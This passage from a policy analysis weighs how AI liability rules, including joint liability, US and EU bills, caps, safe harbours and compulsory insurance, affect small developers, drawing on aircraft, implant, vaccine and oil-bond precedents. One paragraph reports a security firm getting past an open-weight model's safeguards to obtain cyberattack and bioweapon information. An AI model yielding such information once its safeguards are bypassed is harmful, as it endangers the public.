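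Many American courts already apply joint and several liability, which can cover a shortfall by letting a victim collect the whole sum from any company that shares responsibility. That company can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share.

Suppose a start-up with $20 million builds a product on a large developer's model, and the product causes $100 million of harm. A court finds the start-up 70% responsible and the developer 30%.

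| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up pays | $20m | $20m |
| Large developer pays | $80m | $30m |
| Victims go unpaid | None | $50m |

Under joint and several liability, victims have a strong reason to sue the richest company they can connect to the harm. Large developers can pass this cost on to the companies they supply, so the rule hurts them less, and helps small developers less, than it first appears to. Suppose a harm involving a start-up has a 1% chance of happening each year and would leave its supplier paying $50 million in damages owed by others. Supplying the start-up then exposes the large developer to an average of $500,000 a year, which it can add to the start-up's bill.

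The start-up then pays $700,000 a year on average, including $200,000 of expected damages. A rich deployer with the same product and share of the blame would also expect to pay $700,000, or 1% of $70 million. Joint and several liability therefore removes the advantage of being unable to pay, which the start-up keeps under several liability at the victims' expense.

The result is worse for small companies if the developer can't tell which of them are careful. The developer may charge them all for the risk of the least careful, require them to buy insurance, or deal only with large customers. A bank choosing a model has a similar reason to avoid a small developer, because the bank might have to cover the developer's share. Joint and several liability protects victims well, but it also gives companies a reason to consider wealth when they choose business partners.

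### Promises to cover customers' costs

Large developers can use their wealth as a selling point. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material that its AI software had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise, called an indemnity, can attract customers and also commit Microsoft to spending more on avoiding infringement, since Microsoft will pay for any that occurs.

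A start-up can offer the same wording, but its promise protects customers less if it has too little money to pay a large claim. If a customer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $100 million claim, full protection is worth $1 million a year. The same promise from a start-up with $20 million is worth at most $200,000 a year, so the start-up would have to charge at least $800,000 less to match the offer. If one flaw led to such claims against ten customers at once, the promise would be worth only $20,000 a year to each.

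Customers need an indemnity from a developer only if victims can sue them. If only developers were liable, large developers would lose the advantage of being better able to back an indemnity, because a hospital would no longer care whether its supplier could pay. Its patients would care, but they don't choose the supplier. So a legislature that wants small developers to compete on equal terms and victims to be fully compensated has to make sure that small developers can pay, for example through insurance.

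### Open-weight models

Strict liability is hardest on developers that publish their models' weights, because they can't monitor a model's use, withdraw it after an accident or charge users enough to cover the damage. Menlo Ventures' figures imply that, if harm were proportional to usage, damages would take up more than five times as large a share of revenue for open-weight developers as for closed ones.

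People can also remove an open model's safeguards. This problem came up at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, held on 30 September 2026, 葉 reports. Mindgard, a British security company, had got past the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, and obtained dangerous information on cyberattacks and biological weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had nevertheless urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they see as an aid to defence and transparency.

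If strict liability curtailed open-source development, as Kahn fears, competition would suffer, because open-weight models let start-ups such as Character.AI build products without paying a frontier developer. Under a negligence rule, a court could weigh a model's benefits against its dangers by asking whether a reasonable developer would have published it. But a developer would have to predict the court's answer before a release it could not undo, and a large company with other income can more easily afford to be wrong.

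### Moving into customers' markets

Kahn also worries that strict liability could lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that pays for every misuse of its model has a reason to control how people use it, and the surest way to do that is to sell finished products of its own.

Suppose a legal-advice start-up uses a developer's model, and careless use causes $3 million of expected harm a year. The start-up could cut that to $1 million by spending $500,000 a year on checks. If only the developer is liable, and it can't verify that the start-up runs the checks, the start-up will skip them and the developer will pay $3 million. If the developer ran the service itself, it would run the checks, and its total cost would be $1.5 million. Taking over the start-up's business would therefore save the developer $1.5 million a year.

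That saving disappears if the start-up has to pay for harm caused by its own carelessness and has the money to do so, because it would then make the checks without supervision. Freeing start-ups from all liability could thus leave them more exposed to competition from their suppliers. But suppliers can compete with start-ups even without strict liability, as frontier developers did when they took most of the market for AI coding tools.

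### Bills in Congress

Three American proposals divide responsibility differently. Europe already has a law, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

| Rule | Must the developer be at fault? | Who else can be liable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Not if the product has an unreasonably dangerous defect | Deployers that alter or misuse the product, or whose developer can't answer for the harm | Introduced in September 2025 |
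| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes | Operators that knowingly run a dangerous agent | Announced in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | No | The draft is aimed at developers | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, but the product must be defective | Importers, makers of components and companies that substantially modify the product | In force |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

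The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed of the three. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 as *S. 2937* (2025), and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would let people sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out that it has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This may not matter much for AI, because copies of a model are normally identical.

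The claim over a dangerous defect is a strict liability claim, so the developer would owe damages even if it had "exercised all possible care". The design claim is closer to ordinary negligence, since the victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But a court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects usually cause, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The bill's tests apply to the product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution", so it is unclear how they would apply to agents that a developer runs itself, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case.

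The rules for deployers could affect competition more. A deployer that uses a product as intended can have itself dismissed from the case, but only if the developer is also a defendant and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place. A hospital that buys from Google could therefore expect to leave a case early, while one that buys from a start-up with $20 million might have to stay and defend against a $100 million claim. The rule protects patients, but it gives hospitals a strong reason to choose Google. It would also make businesses wary of open-weight models from foreign developers.

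The bill calls a developer and a deployer who both contributed to a harm "jointly and severally liable", but makes each liable only for the portion that its own conduct caused. In practice this is several liability, so victims would lose out if one of the two went bankrupt. The stand-in rule covers some of those losses by making the deployer answer for the developer, but a large developer wouldn't have to pay the share of a start-up deployer that went bankrupt.

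Another provision would help small deployers by stopping developers from using contracts to waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably limit the developer's own liability. Without it, a frontier developer could use its bargaining power to make a start-up pay the damages. The bill doesn't clearly forbid a contract that requires the start-up to reimburse the developer, so developers might still be able to shift some of the cost this way.

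Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to any case filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Liability for earlier harm can't make past conduct more careful, and it would fall mainly on incumbents, since a new company has no past products to be sued over.

Hawley's later bill, written with Senator Chris Murphy, concerns hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced it. The bill would amend the main federal hacking law, which is difficult to apply when an agent acts on its own because it requires proof of intent. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. According to 葉,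 an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking.

The bill carries criminal as well as civil penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison could deter small, careless developers that have too little money to be deterred by damages. It could also frighten off careful founders, because "reasonable" safeguards against hacking are hard to define. Developers of open-weight models would have particular trouble, since a court would have to decide whether safeguards that users can remove count as reasonable.

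Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, goes further. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers at the Senate hearing a week earlier.

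Strict liability suits harm to outsiders, who have no contract with the developer and can't choose a safer agent. They also wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But a careful start-up would have to pay for accidents whose costs would fall on the victims under a negligence rule, so it would need more insurance.

Other senators seem to prefer a fault-based standard. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

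### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. These rules make it more practical for victims to bring AI cases, but they may also create substantial legal work for a small developer before a court decides whether its product was defective.

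The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim, so a company that lost money because a coding agent deleted its files would have to rely on its contract or national law. Developers can normally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which brings the rule somewhat closer to negligence. This defence may be valuable to frontier developers, because many of their systems' failures are new.

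Under the directive, companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim. As a concession to small software companies, the directive lets a manufacturer that builds their software into its product agree by contract not to recover damages from them. A company counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets.

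This concession protects small companies less than it appears to. The manufacturer has to agree to it, and a large one may refuse if it can buy similar software elsewhere. The victim can also still sue the small company directly. The provision is most useful to start-ups that have something the manufacturer badly wants, although those start-ups have the least need of legal help.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. A company has a weaker claim to the exemption if it gives away a model to attract paying customers, or supplies software in return for personal data that it uses commercially.

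A business that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. The exemption therefore protects non-commercial developers while still leaving victims someone to sue. But a start-up that builds on an exempt model is solely liable for the model's defects, whereas it may share that liability with the developer if it builds on a commercial model. The exempt model is free, but the start-up may need more testing and insurance to use it.

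## Caps, immunities and time limits

Governments can also limit liability directly. A cap sets the most a company has to pay, an immunity removes liability for some kinds of harm, and a time limit ends liability some years after a product goes on sale. A cap directly relieves only a company that could have paid more than the cap, although supporters often defend such limits as protection for small companies.

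If D is the damages, K the cap and A a company's assets, its loss is

loss = min(D, K, A)

In the running example, a $5 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 2%. Under strict liability, a $50 million cap halves the precaution's value to a developer with $200 million, from $8 million to $4 million, so the developer stops taking it. The cap makes no difference to a developer with $20 million, which could never lose more than that anyway.

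| Cap | Yearly cost, developer with $200m | Expected harm | Yearly cost, developer with $20m | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7m | $2m | $2m | $10m |
| $50m | $5m | $10m | $2m | $10m |
| $10m | $1m | $10m | $1m | $10m |

The $50 million cap saves the richer developer $2 million a year and adds $8 million to the expected harm from its product. A $10 million cap saves the richer developer $6 million and the poorer one only $1 million. The lower cap also weakens the poorer developer's reason to take cheap precautions. Without a cap, the developer with $20 million would take a precaution that cost $1 million, because it would be worth $1.6 million to that developer. With a $10 million cap, the precaution would be worth only $0.8 million, so the developer would not take it.

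A higher cap would do less damage. The richer developer would still take the $5 million precaution with any cap above $62.5 million, or above $50 million under a negligence rule. But a legislature usually sets one cap for many products, and it would need to know what precautions cost for each.

### Insurance and the fear of ruin

The best argument that caps help small developers is that they would lower insurance costs. a16z recommends both caps and a time limit on suits, and says they would reduce these costs "particularly for smaller developers". It gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible because a rich company can cover its own losses, while a small one may have to buy insurance.

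Suppose an insurer charges the expected damages plus 2% of the most it might have to pay, because it must keep that money available. Without a cap, a fully insured start-up pays $5 million for the precaution, $2 million for expected damages and $2 million for the insurer's extra charge, or $9 million in total. With a $50 million cap, both the start-up and the richer developer drop the precaution. The start-up then pays $5 million for expected damages and $1 million for the extra charge, or $6 million in total. The cap saves the start-up $3 million and the richer developer $2 million, so it narrows the gap between their costs.

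A cap can also save a promising start-up that has no insurance, if the start-up can pay the capped amount and survive. Investors may then back products they would otherwise have avoided. So caps can help entrants, but mainly those that buy insurance or have future profits to protect.

### Small aircraft

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against manufacturers multiplied. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been making planes since around 1930 and could be sued over any plane they had ever built. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for a plane with fewer than 20 seats once it was 18 years old.

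*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this law to test whether pilots take more care when they can't sue the manufacturer. These planes had been designed long before the law, so any change in accidents would have to come from owners and pilots. The study followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes on either side of the age limit before and after the law, allowing for differences between models and years.

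The yearly chance of an accident, which averaged 0.74%, fell by about 11% for planes that lost coverage. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed almost the same fall. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if the law had passed in an earlier year. The final version of the study put the fall at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night, and pilots filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often.

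Ending manufacturers' liability for older planes thus improved safety, but in an unusual setting. Pilots control much of the risk of flying, and manufacturers could do little more to make planes they had already built safer. The study can't show whether manufacturers took less care over new planes, for which they remained liable for 18 years. Its finding applies best to AI users who can prevent the harm themselves, such as programmers who check a coding agent's work, and less well to people who can't, such as a stranger whose files the agent deletes.

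The number of manufacturers recovered. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes, soon started again, and Piper returned to the market in 1995 after a bankruptcy. All three were incumbents. Incumbents gained the most from the law because it immediately ended their liability for about 65% of the existing fleet. A newcomer had no old planes to be sued over, so the old rule had burdened incumbents in particular.

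*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that high liability costs could make flying more dangerous. Aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, which left people flying older planes and raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The recession and very high interest rates of the early 1980s probably contributed to the fall in sales too.

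AI developers replace their models much faster than pilots replace their planes, so an 18-year limit would block few claims. A shorter limit would matter more for open-weight models, which people can keep using after the developer has withdrawn them. Like the aircraft law, a shorter limit would at first help only developers with old products.

### Medical implants

The cost of defending lawsuits can be a bigger problem for a supplier than damages. In June 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients and their spouses then brought 651 suits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

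DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect by comparing implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits.

Implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause, not just patients' fear of implants. Companies of every size patented less, by an estimated 18% to 38%, but the effect was smaller for the six largest patent holders, which could afford to offer suppliers insurance and indemnities. Patents for the materials themselves didn't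 fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

The study measures innovation, not safety or the number of implant makers that closed. Some of the missing implants might have injured people, and Galasso and Luo's estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year doesn't fully account for the injuries avoided.

A cap on damages would have done little for DuPont, which paid none in the cases it won at trial. In 1998 Congress instead passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers leave a case early unless they helped design, test or make the implant, or the material itself was defective. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. The recovery is weaker evidence than the earlier fall in patenting, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them better protection.

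A frontier developer that supplies a small medical start-up is in a position like DuPont's. It earns little from the start-up, but victims have reason to sue it because it has far more money. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw for this reason. But DuPont had little influence over the safety of a jaw implant, whereas the model largely determines how a chatbot behaves. Full immunity for model developers would keep start-ups supplied but remove much of the incentive to make models safe. Immunity with an exception for defective models, like the one for defective materials, would be a compromise if courts can distinguish a flaw in a model from a start-up's misuse of it.

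Limiting liability doesn't always increase innovation. Galasso and Luo's earlier research found that American states had fewer medical-device patents after they reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Doctors who face fewer claims have less reason to buy safer devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, also by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits led large device makers to introduce fewer products in the affected categories, but patenting didn't slow. Liability may therefore discourage some products while still encouraging research into safer ones.

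### Childhood vaccines

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had driven two of its three American makers from the market. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited manufacturers' liability and created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund.

The Act helped keep vaccines available, but it didn't create a market with many makers. Four large companies, Merck, Sanofi, GSK and Pfizer, now make most routine childhood vaccines for the United States. Factories and clinical trials are expensive, and such fixed costs limit the number of firms even when liability is low, as in the entry model.

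Innovation seems to have done better. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that three policies encouraging the use of existing vaccines, including the 1986 Act, led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. The other two policies increased demand without changing liability, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of immunity.

The Act also left other safeguards in place. The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and injured people can still claim from the fund. An American AI developer needs no such approval to release a model, so immunity alone would leave its users with less protection than vaccine recipients have.

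### Immunity in return for precautions

A safe harbour is meant to replace some of the lost incentive by protecting only companies that meet certain conditions. Suppose a developer in the running example would owe nothing if it took the $5 million precaution and passed an audit. Under strict liability alone, a developer with $55 million skips the precaution and expects to pay $5.5 million in damages. If the audit costs $300,000, the developer can get immunity for $5.3 million, so it takes the precaution, which prevents $8 million of expected harm.

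But if the audit costs $1 million, the same developer doesn't join, because immunity would cost it $6 million. A developer with $200 million would still join, since that $6 million is less than the $7 million it now spends on the precaution and damages. At the higher audit fee, therefore, only the richer developer gets immunity, and the smaller one has no reason to be careful. A developer with $20 million wouldn't join even if the audit were free, because it expects to pay only $2 million in damages.

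Customers can widen the gap if they buy only from developers that have passed the audit. The fee is then a cost of entering the market, even though the law calls the scheme voluntary.

The condition also has to require real care. If publishing a $100,000 safety plan were enough, the developer with $200 million would publish the plan and skip the precaution. The expected harm would rise from $2 million to $10 million, and victims would bear all of it.

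### Safe harbours for AI

Three American bills have offered AI developers this kind of exchange.

| Bill | What the developer must do | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Pass an audit by a private body chartered by the state | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Publish detailed documentation and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product |
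| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety plan and a transparency report, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly | Immunity for very large disasters |

SB 813 comes closest to rewarding a real precaution, because auditors would have to find that the developer had reduced serious risks. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, warns that the auditors would depend on developers for their income and might compete by being lenient. California's attorney general could shut down a lax auditor, but might lack the expertise to recognise one. An audit could also go out of date within months as models improve. Haykel also objects that developers short of money might stay out of the scheme, as in the example above.

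The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for the advice they give with an AI system's help. They would therefore have a strong reason to check its answers, and the developer's documentation would help them do so. But the developer would have less reason to improve accuracy in ways its customers can't see. Professionals might also prefer a large developer that could promise to cover their claims, so the bill's immunity for developers wouldn't necessarily help start-ups. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

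The Illinois bill demanded the least of developers. It applied to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion of property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). A developer could owe the full amount if its model caused $900 million of property damage, but might owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. Munis reports that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans. BillTrack50 notes that a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. This would cost little extra for a company that already followed them.

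Small developers would have gained almost nothing directly. The protection covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI Is Backing a Bill to Shield AI Companies*. Start-ups that build on a frontier model might still have benefited if the immunity made that model's developer more willing to supply them.

The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", and OpenAI testified for it. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that the bill offered nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. OpenAI later told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

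The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists the bill's last action as referral to a Senate committee on 18 February. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which became law in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the new law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. These audits are compulsory, whereas under SB 813 a developer could avoid audits by giving up legal protection.

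Connecticut's legislature has approved a voluntary pilot programme for independent organisations that assess AI systems, Transformer reports. A state could use such a pilot to learn how much an assessment costs a small developer, and whether assessors are strict, before it grants immunity to the companies they approve.

Congress could also limit liability by overriding state law. A bipartisan House draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This would work as an immunity only if it also blocked ordinary injury suits in state courts. Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by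 17 September.

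## Compulsory insurance, bonds and shared liability

A financial responsibility requirement makes sure that a developer can pay damages, whereas a cap reduces how much it has to pay. The developer must hold insurance, a bond or a set amount of assets before it may operate. Drivers, builders and companies that transport hazardous waste already face such rules. For AI, a requirement could remove the cost advantage of developers that are unable to pay damages in full, but it could also keep small developers out of the market.

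### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared a minimum asset rule, which bars anyone with less than a set amount of money from taking part in an activity, with compulsory insurance, which lets people with less money take part if they buy cover for the difference.

In the running example, a developer needs $62.5 million in assets before the $5 million precaution is worth taking, so a legislature could bar any developer with less. That would stop the developer with $20 million from causing harm, but would also shut it out of the market however valuable its product. Shavell found that the best minimum is always lower than the harm an accident would cause, because a minimum equal to that harm would exclude too many people whose activities are worthwhile.

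Suppose instead that the developer with $20 million must insure the full $100 million, and that an insurer charges exactly the damages it expects to pay. If the insurer can check whether the developer takes the precaution, full cover costs $2 million a year with it and $10 million without it. The precaution saves $8 million in premiums, so the developer takes it. Its total cost rises from $2 million to $7 million, the same as for the developer with $200 million.

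| Rule for the developer with $20m | Takes precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No | $2m | $10m | $8m |
| Minimum assets of $62.5m | Can't operate | – | – | – |
| Full insurance, insurer sees the precaution | Yes | $7m | $2m | None |
| Full insurance, insurer can't see it | No | $10m | $10m | None |

Developers that have few assets and earn between $2 million and $7 million a year, before safety costs and damages, will leave the market once they have to buy insurance. Their exit is usually efficient. A product that earns $3 million and benefits nobody else isn't worth the $7 million it costs to make it safe and pay for the remaining harm.

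Losing the product is inefficient if its total benefits, including those to other people, exceed $7 million. Even then, closing it may be better than having no rule, because an uninsured developer would skip the precaution and cause $10 million of expected harm. Suppose the product earns $5 million and brings $4 million of benefits to people who don't pay for it. Closing it would leave society $1 million better off than having no rule, though keeping it and making it safely would add another $2 million. If the outside benefits were $6 million, closing it would leave society $1 million worse off than having no rule.

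The requirement can also exclude a worthwhile product if the insurer charges more than the expected damages. If the insurer adds the charge assumed earlier, 2% of the cover, the developer's cost would be $9 million, and the requirement would also exclude products worth between $7 million and $9 million.

A firm may also be unable to afford a premium when it is due, even if its activity would eventually be worth far more than the premium. Shavell argued that this shouldn't exclude firms that can borrow against their future earnings, but many start-ups can't borrow much because their earnings are so uncertain. Without revenue or new investors, the developer with $20 million could pay $7 million a year for less than three years.

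Shavell also found that these requirements tend to be undesirable when the people harmed are the firm's own customers, who already pay less for a product they know is dangerous. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest when AI harms third parties, and weaker when it harms users who don't understand its risks.

### When the insurer can't see the precaution

An insurer that can't tell whether a developer took the precaution must charge the same premium either way. Full cover then removes the incentive to be careful, because the precaution lowers neither the premium nor the damages the developer pays. The insurer expects this and charges $10 million. Victims are compensated, but accidents are as common as they were without the rule, and more developers leave the market.

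Insurance can even make a developer less careful than it would be without cover. The uninsured developer with $20 million would take a $1 million precaution, but with full cover it would skip that one as well. A deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays itself, restores some of the incentive. If the developer had to pay the first $15 million, the $1 million precaution would be worth $1.2 million to it. But the deductible can't usefully exceed what the developer has left after paying its premium, so a high premium limits how much incentive the deductible can restore.

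Shavell concluded that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset minimum when insurers can observe care, but that either may be better when they can't. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh changed the model so that care reduces the size of the harm, not its probability, and found that a complete ban on people who can't pay may then be best. In the running example, a developer with $20 million gains nothing by cutting a $100 million loss to $50 million, because it would lose its $20 million either way. Many AI safeguards reduce the size of the harm, such as monitoring that lets a developer shut down a rogue agent quickly.

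### Texas oil producers

The best evidence of how an insurance or bond requirement changes a market comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a rule that took effect in March 2002 and required every producer to hold a bond. Under most of these bonds, an insurer promises to pay the state if the producer goes out of business and leaves behind unplugged wells or pollution. An insurer that pays can try to recover the money from the producer, so a bond reduces the producer's incentive to be careful by less than ordinary insurance does.

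Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, but those with a clean record could pay a $100 annual fee instead, and most did. The new bonds were not large. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with one $25,000 bond. According to an earlier version of the study (Boomhower, 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*), insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, but could charge more than 10% to 15% if a producer was short of money or had a poor safety record. A $25,000 bond would cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%. Producers in the smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year, so the higher price would take about 14% or more of their revenue.

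Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, and they couldn't choose the month. A producer that renewed in March 2002 needed a bond eleven months before one that renewed in February 2003, for reasons unrelated to its safety. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers with and without bonds in the same month, when they faced the same oil price. To measure exits, he compared producers whose renewals fell just before and just after the rule began.

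The following exit rates, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, cover producers that were already active before 1997.

| Size of producer | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the first year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |
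| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% |

Many of these producers would have left anyway. Boomhower attributes about 5 to 7 percentage points of the 14.9% to the rule in the main estimates. A comparison with Louisiana, which didn't change its rules at the time, gave an estimate of 7.5 points.

Departing producers abandoned about 0.025 wells per lease (a parcel of land where a producer may drill), down from about 0.08. This reduced the number of such wells left to the state from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%, or 51% in a comparison with Louisiana. These last results are less certain than the exit figures because they compare several years before and after the law, when other things also changed. But the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports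 that violations fell only among small drillers, as one would expect if the bonds were responsible.

Output moved towards larger firms. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the first year, compared with 9.0% in nearby years. For the most productive leases, the rate rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Small producers that stayed in business cut their output by about 5%. Boomhower found that most of the production went to larger companies with better environmental records, while some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. In the earlier version of the study, producers that left had committed 42% more violations per well than those that stayed.

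The rule drove out small firms and left the largest untouched, which is part of what the entrenchment argument predicts. But it did so mainly by ending a subsidy that victims and taxpayers had been paying to the least careful producers, and it hardly concentrated the market. Texas had about 5,300 producers in 2001, so a loss of 5% to 7% would still leave roughly 5,000, and a producer needed only about $1 million in yearly revenue to be in the largest fifth.

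Armitage and colleagues found that even with bonds in place, owners can still escape the cost of plugging old wells by selling them to poorer companies. Low bonds help explain why. A $25,000 bond for ten wells provides only $2,500 for each, but plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, according to the Ford School at the University of Michigan.

An AI market would lose more if small developers left than the Texas oil market did when small producers closed. Oil from one well is much like oil from another, and its price depends on the world market, so Texas drivers lost nothing when a small producer closed. Other companies could also still run its wells. An AI start-up may be the only company working on its idea, or its low prices may keep an incumbent's prices down.

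Insurers also knew far more about wells than they do about AI. They could look up a producer's violations, count its wells and estimate what it would cost to plug them. The most they could lose on a small bond was $25,000. An AI insurer has to judge precautions that nobody has tested for long, when losses could reach billions of dollars. If it can't tell careful start-ups from careless ones, it will charge both a high price, and the insurance requirement will drive out the careful ones too.

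### What AI developers can insure in 2026

In 2026 insurers were trying to take on less of this risk. The Washington think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 insurers asked state regulators that year for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim in which AI played no real part.

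Insurers with permission to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it. Most business policies don't mention AI and so probably still cover some of its harms, especially injuries and damage to property. But insurers haven't included the cost of this cover in their premiums, and they could withdraw it when a policy is renewed.

The largest developers can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, a fifth of what Anthropic paid in its copyright settlement. According to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026), some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. Others have looked at captives, which are insurers that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can help a developer save for a bad year, but it adds no outside money for victims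 unless it buys cover from other insurers.

By contrast, a few specialist insurers do cover AI. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, without requiring proof of why it failed. Armilla's and AIUC's limits would cover many small companies' claims, but at most half of the $100 million loss in the running example. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded even more, over $240 million, for a single fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software.

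Little public information exists about what a start-up pays for such cover. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, lists affordability for smaller businesses among the obstacles. Part of the price is probably a fixed cost, as with an audit, because an insurer has to examine a product's safeguards however few users the product has.

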